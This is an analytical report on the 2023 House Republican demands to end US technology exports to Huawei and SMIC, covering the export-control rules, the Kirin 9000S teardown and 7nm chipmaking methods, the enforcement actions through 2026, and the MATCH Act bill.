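# The 2023 call by the House China committee's chair to end US exports to Huawei and SMIC

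## What the lawmakers asked for and the export rules already in force

In September 2023 Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called on the US Commerce Department to end all exports of American technology to Huawei and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). Huawei is a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, and SMIC is China's largest contract chipmaker, manufacturing chips that other companies design. Huawei had just begun selling the Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC had made the phone's main processor, the Kirin 9000S, with a more advanced process than US officials had intended the export controls to allow. A week later ten House Republicans, including Gallagher, sent the department seven demands. Parts of the list were already law, and the department had no power to carry out some of the rest.

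### The statement and the two letters

The phone appeared in late August, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, according to Al Jazeera's *US Republicans demand full sanctions, charges against China's Huawei, SMIC*. On 4 September Bloomberg News published a teardown it had commissioned, which identified the processor as a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC.

In a statement on 6 September, Gallagher argued that the chip "likely could not be produced without US technology" and that SMIC therefore "may have violated" the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad. The South China Morning Post's *US lawmaker calls for end to all tech exports to Huawei, SMIC* reports that he called for an end to all US technology exports to both firms. Bloomberg's *China's Top Chipmaker Appears to Have Violated Sanctions, US Congressman Says*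 (2023) noted that this would include older technology that American firms could still lawfully sell, so the proposal went well beyond enforcing the existing rules. On the same day, Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told reporters in The Hague that SMIC appeared to have broken the rules.

On 14 September McCaul, Gallagher and eight colleagues wrote to Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Their letter, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) published, contains the seven demands and a request for a briefing by 28 September. On 6 October McCaul and Gallagher alone wrote to Jake Sullivan, the National Security Adviser, bypassing the department. This second letter, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) also released,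 repeated the call for sanctions on both companies and added three requests about China more broadly: tighter chip rules, licensing for cloud computing, and automatic blacklisting of firms that fail to undergo an inspection within 60 days.

The accusation grew firmer over that month. In his first statement, Gallagher used the words "may have violated". On 14 September, the ten signers wrote that the reports "suggest a violation", but one paragraph later they treated the violation as a fact. By 6 October, the wording was "repeated violations of U.S. law". In *Chairman Gallagher Calls for Export Controls*, a statement of 7 October, Gallagher (2023) said without qualification that the chip broke "our own export rules". Neither October text cites a new finding about how SMIC made the chip.

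### Who was asking

The September statement was Gallagher's own, and none of these documents cites a committee vote, so headlines about "the House China committee" can mislead. The Select Committee also had no power to order anything. When it was created, Han explained in *13 Republicans named to new US committee on China* that it could hold hearings and recommend policy but could not make or amend laws.

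All ten signers of the September letter were Republicans, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Leads House Chairs Urging Action Against Huawei and SMIC* (2023). Four chaired full committees: McCaul, Gallagher, Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Energy and Commerce, and Mike Rogers of Armed Services. The others were Ann Wagner, the vice chair of Foreign Affairs, and five subcommittee chairs. Only Gallagher sat on the Select Committee at the time. Two other signers, Gus Bilirakis and Young Kim, appear on the later roster in the Clerk of the House's *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition*.

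Gallagher had wanted most of this before the Mate 60 Pro gave him a much better occasion to ask for it. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that at a July hearing he pressed the Commerce official Thea Kendler to seek an inter-agency vote on denying Huawei all US technology. Kendler replied that rules covering a whole technology sector were perhaps more effective than listing a single company.

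Democrats shared the worry about the chip, though none signed the list. Mark Warner, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Semafor that he was "very concerned" and that the area "might need additional sanctions". Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, had joined Gallagher in July in a letter asking Raimondo to tighten the 2022 chip rules (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Administration must strengthen export controls to maintain technological edge over Chinese military*, 2023). He later moved closer to the Republicans on Huawei, and in October 2024 he and Gallagher's successor asked Commerce to act against the company's hidden network of chip plants (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Urge Action Against Huawei's Clandestine Chip Network*, 2024).

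### Nodes and lithography

The rules use a few chipmaking terms. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, which the industry labels in nanometres, such as 28nm, 14nm, 7nm or 5nm. The label no longer corresponds to any measurement on the chip, but a smaller number means denser circuits, and so more computing for the same area and power.

Lithography machines print those circuits by projecting ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. To print the finest features of a 7nm chip with them, a manufacturer has to expose the same layer several times, which is slow and ruins more chips. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and can print the same features in one exposure. No manufacturer has sold one to China, and many people had taken that to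 mean SMIC could not make 7nm chips.

### How the controls worked in 2023

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most goods, software and technology of American origin, along with some foreign goods. Many of these items can be exported to an ordinary Chinese customer without a licence. But if the customer is on the Entity List, the seller must first get an export licence from BIS, even for everyday items.

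Each entry on the list also has a review policy, which sets how officials treat applications. Under case-by-case review, they judge each deal on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they will probably refuse unless the applicant makes a strong case that the sale will not harm national security, according to Faegre Drinker's *SMIC, 60 More Entities Added to the Entity List* (2020). Under a policy of denial, applicants cannot win approval even by making such a case.

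A panel of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the list. It can add an entry by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to change one. As worded, this rule would have let a single department block a harsher review policy for Huawei or SMIC, since both already had entries. BIS can also write new general rules, as it did for Huawei in 2020.

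The US Bureau of Industry and Security added Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019, along with 68 affiliates, including HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm. The bureau's rule, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), required a licence to supply them with any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, with a presumption that applications would be denied. Two more rounds of additions brought the number of Huawei entities on the list to 153 by August 2020.

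That left a large gap, because Huawei could still design a chip and have a foreign factory make it. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2020) closed part of the gap by applying the FDPR to Huawei. The first version applied only if Huawei was involved in the design or production. Commenters pointed out that Huawei could buy chips designed by others, and in August BIS dropped the condition in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020).

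BIS later set out the resulting test in a series of questions and answers, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022). For a chip that comes out of a foreign factory, it runs like this:

1. **Is the chip a product of American technology?** It qualifies if it is the direct product of US software or technology in certain listed categories. It also qualifies if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself a direct product of such technology. The second route is very wide. BIS counts equipment at any stage of production, testing included, so one American machine on the line can be enough.
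2. **Is Huawei involved, and does the seller know it?** The rule applies when the seller knows that the chip will go into something that a company with a "footnote 1" mark on the Entity List makes, buys or orders. It also applies when the seller knows that such a company is a party to the deal. Huawei and its listed affiliates had that mark in 2023.
3. **Does the seller have a licence?** If the first two answers are yes, the seller needs one, whatever its nationality and even if the chip never leaves China. BIS presumes denial, except that it reviews case by case items that can support telecoms equipment only below the 5G level.

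For the Kirin 9000S, the first step depends on which tools SMIC used. The second is easy, since SMIC made the chip for Huawei. On the third, Bloomberg reported in September 2023 that it was unclear whether SMIC held a licence to supply Huawei.

SMIC faced milder restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added it and ten related entities to the Entity List in December 2020, citing ties to the Chinese military. The rule, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), requires a licence for everything subject to the EAR, but sets a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, including EUV technology. BIS reviews applications for other items case by case. On a plain reading, a machine that can serve both a 28nm line and a 7nm line is not uniquely required for the 7nm line, so the presumption of denial would not cover it. Lawyers noticed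 at once that BIS had not specified which items it meant, as Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist* shows.

Officials thought they were acting early when they added SMIC to the Entity List in 2020. One told reporters that SMIC mostly made older chips and "certainly would need a U.S. tool" to reach production at 10nm, and called the policy a forward-looking red line, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020).

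The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added to these controls on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment based on what they do and where they go, so the controls also apply to Chinese firms that are not on any list. From 12 October, BIS also restricted Americans from supporting chip production at certain Chinese plants. The aim was to stop China's chipmakers advancing beyond 14nm, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Republicans demand total Huawei sanctions after chip milestone*.

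### The seven demands against the existing rules

| Demand of 14 September 2023 | In force at the time | What would have been new |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create a sanctions authority for Chinese firms that flout US technology controls, and use it to put full blocking sanctions on both companies | Export licensing; a ban on US investment in SMIC | Frozen assets and an end to all dealings with Americans |
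| 2. Bar imports of SMIC-made chips, particularly those that pose security risks | No general ban on importing them | The ban |
| 3. Put both companies and all their subsidiaries on the Entity List, with an FDPR designation | Both companies and many affiliates listed; FDPR designation for Huawei only | The designation for SMIC; listing of the remaining subsidiaries |
| 4. Adopt a policy of denial for Huawei, its subsidiaries, spin-offs and successors, such as Honor | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review below 5G; Honor not listed | An end to case-by-case approvals; coverage of Honor, a phone brand that Huawei sold in 2020 |
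| 5. Adopt a policy of denial for SMIC on all items, and remove all licence exceptions | Presumption of denial only for items uniquely required at 10nm and below; no licence exceptions since 2020 | Refusals for older-generation items. The part about exceptions was already law |
| 6. Revoke all existing licences for both | Licences stayed valid after approval | An immediate stop to licensed trade |
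| 7. Pursue criminal charges against executives of both | A federal indictment of Huawei, mainly over dealings with Iran | Charges against executives over the chip |

The main new element of the third demand was the FDPR designation for SMIC, since both companies had been on the Entity List for years. The rule already restricted what SMIC could supply to Huawei, but not what other firms could supply to SMIC. With the designation, a Dutch or Japanese company would have needed a US licence to sell SMIC a machine built with listed American technology. This might have hurt SMIC's factories more than any other demand except sanctions.

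Estevez could not have met three of the demands on his own authority. The Treasury administers blocking sanctions under the president's emergency powers, and the Justice Department brings criminal charges. The import statute the signers cited lets the president restrict goods from a person who has violated national-security export controls, so the second demand depends on a violation that the signers had only inferred from press reports.

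The signers' remedies also differ in law. Gallagher's statement amounts to a call for an export ban, which would stop American technology from reaching a company under existing licences as well as new ones. Under a policy of denial, BIS would refuse new applications but leave existing licences in force, which is why the signers separately demanded that those be revoked. Neither measure would freeze a company's money or stop it from selling to American customers.

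Under full blocking sanctions, the government freezes whatever a company owns within US jurisdiction, and Americans may not buy from it, sell to it, lend to it or process its payments. McCaul and Gallagher told Sullivan that this would cut the two firms off "completely from U.S. technology and the U.S. financial system". A foreign supplier whose dollar payments clear through an American bank would be affected even if nothing it sold came under the EAR. The financial limits already on SMIC were much lighter. The Defense Department had named it a Chinese military company, and Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 60 Companies to Its Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020) describes a November 2020 order that barred Americans from investing in such firms. The order did not restrict trade with them.

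### How much trade was at stake

The Entity List "is not a blanket embargo", Estevez told the Foreign Affairs Committee in February 2023. He added that Huawei could still buy technology below the 5G and cloud-computing levels. (The account comes from the Coalition for a Prosperous America (2023), a group that favours tougher sanctions.) The best figures for what BIS let through are older. They cover applications between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021, and Congress released them that October. Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* gives the detail:

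| | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 169 | 206 |
| Approved | 113 | 188 |
| Value approved | $61.4 billion | $41.9 billion |
| Returned without action | 48 | 17 |
| Denied | 2 | 1 |

BIS very rarely refused applications outright, even though the companies were under at least a partial presumption of denial. It also returned 48 Huawei applications, worth $29.8 billion, and some of these may have been refusals in effect, because applicants may withdraw when they sense opposition. Exporters also tend to apply only for sales they expect BIS to approve. BIS noted that chips made up nearly half of the less sensitive items, and that in many cases the end user was neither Huawei nor SMIC.

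In the released data, SMIC accounts for 62 per cent of the approved licences and 41 per cent of their value. The Reuters story on Gallagher's statement, in the South China Morning Post, attributes about 90 per cent of the licences to sales to SMIC. That widely repeated number appears to be wrong. The figure close to 90 per cent is the share of SMIC applications that BIS approved.

The ten signers wrote that BIS had granted licences worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" to companies under Communist Party control, "such as SMIC". No published figure reaches that. The licences in the 2021 release total $103 billion for Huawei and SMIC together. McCaul's other figure, from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023), is $23 billion in licences approved between 3 January and 31 March 2022 for all China-based companies on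 the Entity List. BIS denied 8 per cent of licences in that period. The two figures add up to about $126 billion, but they cover separate periods and different groups of companies.

The claim could still be true of the whole group. If BIS had approved $23 billion every quarter from November 2020 to September 2023, the total would be around $260 billion. But that estimate extrapolates from a single quarter and provides very little information about SMIC.

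All of these sums are also values licensed, not values shipped. A licence caps what the seller may deliver, normally over four years, and the customer may order much less or nothing. SMIC reported revenue of about $5.4 billion for all of 2021, so it is very unlikely to have received $41.9 billion in goods in anything close to the period over which the licences were approved. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* quotes a statement BIS made when it handed over the data, warning that approvals alone give little insight into actual exports. The bureau had an obvious interest in playing the numbers down, but it was right about this. A total cutoff would have ended a trade probably worth billions of dollars a year, but the licence figures don't support a much more precise estimate.

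## What the phone teardown showed and whether it proved a violation

TechInsights, the Ottawa firm that took the Mate 60 Pro apart for Bloomberg, worked out the chip's process node from the size of its features. It measured the chip's pitches, which are the distances between repeated features. Fin pitch is the spacing of the fins, the thin silicon ridges that carry current through a transistor. Gate pitch is the spacing of the electrodes that switch the current on and off, and lower metal pitch is the spacing of the finest wires in the layers above. Early results showed features smaller than those of SMIC's 14nm process but larger than any TechInsights had seen at 5nm. TechInsights then concluded from the pitch measurements that the chip was 7nm.

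Pitches are less useful for identifying the factory, because SMIC's N+2 process, its second version of 7nm, is reputedly a close copy of the 7nm process of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. TechInsights attributed the chip to SMIC from "various identifying features on the die" (the piece of silicon itself), but did not list them in its announcement.

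The coarser pitches rule out the possibility that Huawei was using up TSMC chips it had hoarded before the 2020 rules cut off its supply. The new processor was almost the same size as the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei on a 5nm process (107 square millimetres against 105), but this reflects Huawei's design more than the factory, since a coarser process probably fits fewer transistors into the same area. A second teardown, Yole Group's *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s SoC in HUAWEI Mate 60 Pro*, also confirmed that the two chips came from different processes, though its analysts only "assumed" that the new one was SMIC's N+2.

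The 7nm finding therefore looks solid. The conclusion that SMIC made the chip depends more on one laboratory's reading of the die, but SMIC was China's most advanced processor maker, and it is hard to think of another plausible candidate.

### How repeated exposures make 7nm features

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light, λ, and on the numerical aperture of its lens, NA, which describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers:

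smallest line width = k₁ × λ / NA

The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process, and for repeated lines it cannot fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193nm and have an aperture of 1.35. At the limit, they can print lines about 36nm wide with gaps of the same width, which is a pitch of about 72nm. In practice, manufacturers reach a pitch of about 80nm. A 7nm process needs a pitch of roughly 40nm for its wires and an even smaller one for its fins.

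Chipmakers do this by building one layer in several passes. They can print every second line, etch those lines into the wafer, coat it again and print the missing lines in between, but the second pattern has to land within a few nanometres of the right place. Alternatively, they can print lines at a pitch of 80nm, deposit a thin film on both sides of each line and then remove the line. This leaves two thin walls in place of each line, halving the pitch to 40nm. Repeating the process reduces it to 20nm. The walls automatically form in accurate positions, but the factory needs further exposures to cut away unwanted parts of the pattern.

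All of this adds steps to the manufacturing process. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* lists hundreds of steps for making the chip. Each extra step is another chance to ruin it, and the losses compound. If, hypothetically, 99.9 per cent of chips survived each step, 61 per cent would survive 500 steps and 50 per cent would survive 700.

SMIC's actual yield was roughly 50 per cent in 2023, according to industry sources cited in *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. TSMC had reached 76 per cent in its early 7nm production in 2017. Using CSIS's figures of $10,000 and 550 Kirin chips per wafer, each working chip costs about $36 at SMIC's yield and $24 at TSMC's. TSMC was not yet using EUV either, so SMIC's lack of EUV machines can't fully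 explain its poor yield. Inexperience with the process probably accounts for much of it.

### Whether the chip should have been a surprise

TSMC was mass-producing 7nm chips with DUV machines by 2018, so the method was already known. SMIC had also used it before. In July 2022, TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported 7nm features in an SMIC-made chip from a bitcoin-mining machine. Clarke wrote in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that informed people in the industry had fully expected it. Others questioned the 7nm label because the fins were further apart than on TSMC's 10nm process, as Design & Reuse's *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (2022) explains.

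The Kirin 9000S was harder to make than the bitcoin-mining chip because phone processors, unlike bitcoin miners, need dense on-chip memory, and a small defect in that memory can spoil the chip. TechInsights had said in 2022 that the mining chip might lead to a "true 7nm process" with such memory. The Kirin had that memory, so it was real progress, but SMIC had been working on its N+2 process since at least early 2020, well before the October 2022 controls. Chinese executives were publicly discussing a 7nm Huawei phone chip in July 2023. CSIS found Washington's surprise more surprising than the chip itself, which seems fair on this evidence.

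In their October letter to Sullivan, McCaul and Gallagher (2023) described SMIC as "more advanced than any current U.S.-based foundry". This was about right if a foundry is a company whose business is making chips for others. GlobalFoundries had abandoned its 7nm process in 2018, and its most advanced American production was at 12nm. Samsung's plant in Texas was at 14nm, and TSMC's new plant in Arizona did not begin volume production until late 2024.

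But Intel was making its own processors in Oregon and Arizona on a process called Intel 7, which is about as dense as TSMC's 7nm, and in far larger quantities than SMIC could. It had also begun to use Intel 4, a denser process that uses EUV. Intel had opened its factories to outside customers, although it made few advanced chips for them. *US Commerce Secretary Vows 'Strongest Action' on Huawei Chip Issue* (Xie, 2023) quotes a report that December from McCaul's own committee, which named Intel, TSMC and Samsung as the companies previously capable of 7nm. So the claim holds only for contract manufacturers, not for American chipmaking as a whole. The letter also blamed BIS for the comparison, although GlobalFoundries had stopped developing more advanced processes mainly because of the cost.

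### Applying the Foreign Direct Product Rule to one wafer

Whether SMIC broke the rule Gallagher cited, the Huawei version of the FDPR, doesn't depend on how advanced the chip was. SMIC would have needed a licence to make Huawei even a 28nm chip on the same equipment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* treats wafers as foreign-produced items, whether finished or unfinished. Under the bureau's guidance, SMIC could not avoid the licence requirement by sending a wafer of Kirin 9000S chips from its Shanghai plant to another Chinese company for packaging if it knew the chips were for Huawei. Huawei could also be liable, because a company may not buy or use goods when it knows that the sale violates the regulations.

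| Question about the wafer | Does a violation depend on it? | Does the teardown answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did a factory outside the US make it? | Yes | Yes: SMIC |
| Did the maker know it was for Huawei? | Yes | In effect, since Huawei designed the chip and sold it in its own phone |
| Is it a 7nm chip? | No | Yes |
| Did the factory or the designers use American technology of the listed kinds? | Yes | No |
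| When did SMIC buy its tools? | No | No |
| Did BIS license the transfer? | Yes | No |

Gallagher had only inferred that the chip depended on American technology. Measuring a chip can't confirm this, because the silicon doesn't show which company made the machines used to produce it. TechInsights had headlined a 2022 study of the mining chip *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, although the text mentioned only restrictions on the most advanced equipment.

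The inference was still sound. According to CSIS, no 7nm factory anywhere works without controlled American technology, and its industry sources said that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than a tenth of the types of advanced equipment such a plant needs. One essential machine is enough for the rule to apply, even if an American company built it in Singapore or Malaysia, provided that the machine is a direct product of the listed US technology.

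In March 2024 Koc and Hawkins (2024), in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor*, also reported, citing anonymous sources, that SMIC had made the chip with equipment from two California companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research. SMIC, Huawei and Lam did not respond, and Applied Materials and BIS declined to comment, so the report is not an admission by any of them. But it matches what one would expect from the engineering.

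Under the BIS guidance, a chip designed with the listed US technology can fall under the rule even if the factory has no American machines. CSIS thought it highly likely that Huawei had designed the chip with American software, probably pirated, because Huawei had announced its own tools for 14nm design only in March 2023.

### The missing licence and the date of the tools

The main remaining gap in the accusation is whether SMIC had a licence for this chip. BIS does not publish individual licences, and no public document shows whether it granted one. Doing so would have gone against its presumption of denial, because the Kirin has a 5G modem.

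Estevez, whose bureau would have issued any licence, gave the most informative answer so far. When McCaul asked at a House hearing on 21 March 2024 whether SMIC had broken the rules, Estevez said "potentially yes. We will have to assess" (Alper and Freifeld, 2024, *China's SMIC may have violated US export curbs to make Huawei chip*). The South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker SMIC 'potentially' broke US law* reports that he added "We'll assume that it was SMIC" and would not discuss any investigation. An official who knew of a licence would have had little reason to answer that way. This is only indirect evidence, but together with the evidence on tools it makes a violation of the FDPR likely. The evidence doesn't justify the flat statements that Gallagher and McCaul were already making by October 2023.

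AJOT's fuller account of the hearing, *SMIC 'potentially' broke law if it made Huawei chip, US says*, also quotes Estevez as saying that SMIC "did access tools before we put in our tool controls". Koc and Hawkins had likewise reported that SMIC obtained the American machines before October 2022. Deliveries before that date did not breach the October 2022 rules, which restrict the supply of equipment to advanced plants. But the timing is no defence under the Huawei rule, which, as CSIS points out, covers what a factory produces with the equipment, whenever it bought the machines.

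Deliveries made before October 2022 were not necessarily lawful either, because SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020. BIS (2026) announced in February 2026 that Applied Materials had agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping ion implanters to a listed Chinese company in 2021 and 2022 through its Korean subsidiary, without a licence. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts. The bureau's press release does not name the customer, but Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) identifies it as SMIC and reports 56 shipments worth about $126 million. So at least some of the American equipment that SMIC received before October 2022 reached it illegally. Neither source says that these machines went to the 7nm line.

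In November 2024, McCaul also accused SMIC of diverting equipment licensed for its older factories to its most advanced one. McCaul (2024) called the 7nm chips a "smoking gun", and then asked BIS to inspect SMIC's plants to verify that it was keeping to its licences. The chips don't prove diversion, since SMIC could also have made them with machines it had bought lawfully for the advanced plant. CSIS had heard conflicting accounts a year earlier. One industry source described illegal diversion of materials and spare parts as "rampant", while others said that rumours of complete machines being diverted were entirely false and that third parties were diverting the parts.

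### The enforcement record to December 2026

As of December 2026, the US government does not appear to have charged SMIC, penalised it or published a finding against it over the Kirin 9000S. BIS said in September 2023 that it was looking into the "purported" 7nm chip, but it seems to have published no result. It has instead penalised companies that sold to SMIC. Almost every case in a run of BIS penalties at the start of 2026 involved goods for SMIC, according to Kharon, a sanctions-risk research firm. A Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) statement of 16 November counts seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and does not mention SMIC.

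BIS has enforced the Huawei rule against a foreign manufacturer. According to BIS, the German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay about $36 million for supplying Huawei without a licence between 2020 and 2024. The sensors and software it supplied were worth about $72 million and fell under the FDPR. The same legal theory would apply to SMIC's chips. But Bosch reported itself and cooperated, while SMIC's factories and records are in China, where American investigators can't simply demand access. The lack of a case against SMIC is therefore only weak evidence that it complied.

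## How the Commerce Department and Congress responded to each demand

The Commerce Department first responded to the teardown in September 2023, saying it was trying to learn more about the "character and composition" of the purported 7nm chip. It had not yet accepted that the chip was made on a 7nm process. Members of Congress questioned Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about the chip on 19 September, five days after the ten Republicans sent their demands.

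Darrell Issa, a California Republican, told Raimondo that Huawei had "bushwhacked" her by launching the phone during her visit to China. She said the news had upset her. According to the transcript in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Chips on the Table* (2024), she said the only good news was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale". She put no number on "scale", and a lack of evidence two weeks after the teardown reveals little about SMIC's capacity. She would not discuss particular investigations, but promised that the department looked into every credible report of evasion.

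In her next answer, she described export controls as defence and told another member that "what we do on offense matters so much more", meaning investment in American manufacturing. This view helps explain why she was not planning a total cutoff.

By 4 October Raimondo's tone was sharper. She told a Senate hearing that the reports were "incredibly disturbing" and that "we need different tools" to enforce the controls (Lim, 2023, *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone*). As evidence that the department enforced its rules, she cited a $300 million fine on Seagate, an American hard drive maker, for sales to Huawei, though that fine dated from April, months before the phone was released. In December she complained that BIS had a budget of only about $200 million, and promised the "strongest action possible" over the chip.

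Commerce Department officials were still defending a limited policy. Rozman Kendler (2023), whom Gallagher had pressed on Huawei in July, told a House subcommittee on 12 December that BIS used a "scalpel approach" and was "not interested in decoupling". She cited SMIC's removal of 14nm production from the services listed on its website as a sign that the controls were working. This was weak evidence, because Huawei was by then selling phones with a 7nm chip made by SMIC.

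### The rules of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued three rules on 17 October. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), mentions neither Huawei nor SMIC. The first rule changed the test for which AI chips need a licence. It also required a licence to send those chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever in the world the chips were going, to stop Chinese firms buying through foreign subsidiaries. Huawei had gained little or nothing from the gaps this rule closed, because it already needed a licence for everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations.

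The second rule covered chipmaking equipment and mattered more to SMIC. It took effect on 17 November and added more types of machine to the controls on all of China. A foreign product normally comes under the EAR only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) cut that share to zero for some foreign-made DUV lithography machines, so a single American component could bring one under the EAR. The change applied only to machines going to advanced plants, and not where the exporting country had its own controls on them.

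The third rule added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List and applied the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to them. Foundries, including SMIC, then needed a licence to make chips for them.

None of this gave the ten signers what they had asked for on either company. SMIC remained under a milder review policy and had no FDPR designation of its own, and its older plants could still buy under licence.

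BIS had almost certainly been preparing the rules before the phone appeared. The equipment rule addresses 43 public comments on the October 2022 controls, sorted into 63 topics, and fills 32 pages of the Federal Register. Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi had asked for tighter rules in July. Rozman Kendler called the package "targeted, appropriate adjustments" and said it did not represent new policy objectives. The phone may have affected some details or the timing, but the rules are poor evidence that the lawmakers' campaign succeeded.

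One public commenter raised an issue that was later disputed, warning that Chinese foundries might resell machines, or a whole production line, to companies making military products. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that such transfers already needed its permission, that equipment suppliers usually had staff on site, and that Chinese import certificates helped officials detect diversion.

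### Licences suspended and revoked

The first action aimed at SMIC itself took the form of letters to suppliers rather than a published rule. Reuters reported in February 2024 that the Commerce Department had written to dozens of American suppliers late in 2023, suspending their permission to sell to SMIC South in Shanghai. SMIC South is the company's most advanced plant and the one that lawmakers linked to the Kirin 9000S. The letters applied only to that plant.

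On 7 May 2024 Commerce revoked licences that had let two American chipmakers, Intel and Qualcomm, sell to Huawei. Intel, which had been supplying processors for Huawei's laptops, told investors that it had lost licences to export consumer products to a customer in China. Qualcomm said it could no longer sell Huawei 4G chips and certain other products, including Wi-Fi chips. It had already told investors that it expected its chip sales to Huawei to end soon, so the revocation mostly brought that loss forward. Commerce confirmed only that it had revoked "certain licenses", while the sixth demand had been to revoke all of them.

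### What McCaul still wanted in November 2024

McCaul thought this was far from enough. On 4 November 2024 he wrote to Estevez that SMIC South was the only part of the company facing a presumption of denial, while the rest faced "little to no restrictions". The latter claim is an exaggeration, because every listed SMIC company needed a licence for anything subject to the EAR. But BIS had approved about nine in ten SMIC applications in the figures Congress released in 2021, so the licence requirement may not have stopped much.

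His best example was a "wafer bridge", a link for moving wafers directly between neighbouring buildings. He wrote, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, that one joined SMIC South to a plant without the same restrictions. BIS could therefore refuse to license a machine for the first building and approve the same machine for the second. He also argued that Chinese law lets the government force companies to hand over equipment, whatever they have promised in a licence application. If he was right about that, the assurances BIS gave in its 2023 rule were worth much less.

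McCaul's request was milder than the one he had signed a year earlier, which called on BIS to revoke every SMIC licence at once. He now asked BIS to inspect all of SMIC's plants, and to pause existing licences only if China refused a full audit of the company's plants and books. Beijing would probably have refused, so the proposal would probably have led to a pause anyway. He also raised the possibility of criminal prosecutions, so the fifth, sixth and seventh demands were all, in his view, still open.

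### The December 2024 rule and the Ascend guidance

Four weeks later, on 2 December 2024, BIS added 140 entities to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers. It also created a new version of the FDPR for chipmaking equipment going to a short list of advanced plants, including some of SMIC's.

This was close to the third demand, but BIS made a large exemption for equipment exported from about 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. Two of the most important foreign suppliers of such equipment are Japan's Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the DUV machines SMIC needs. The exemption left both to their own governments' controls. The rule affected exports from places such as South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia, where some American toolmakers have factories.

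The third demand also covered all remaining subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that would have automatically extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed ones. That November, under a trade truce with China, it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026.

On 13 May 2025 BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. It warned companies that the 910B, 910C and 910D had probably been made in breach of US export controls, and that anyone who bought or used them without permission risked penalties. An early version of the announcement said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke the rules, but BIS soon dropped that wording.

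The guidance is the closest BIS has come to adopting the signers' reasoning about the Kirin 9000S. But BIS was warning buyers and users, and it did not charge Huawei or make a finding about the phone chip.

BIS has collected its penalties from suppliers. In their 2026 settlements, Applied Materials paid about twice the value of its shipments to SMIC, and Bosch paid about half the value of what it had supplied to Huawei. These penalties give suppliers a reason to be careful, but they do not meet the demand for charges against Huawei and SMIC executives.

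### What the MATCH Act would require

On 2 April 2026, Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced a bill that would go much further, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act. It had six Republican and five Democratic sponsors at introduction, including John Moolenaar, who succeeded Gallagher as chair of the Select Committee.

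The bill restricts what companies may sell to a "covered facility". The term covers any plant in China that produces advanced chips, except existing plants that foreign companies own. A facility also counts if Huawei owns or controls it, has ever done so, or directs its manufacturing.

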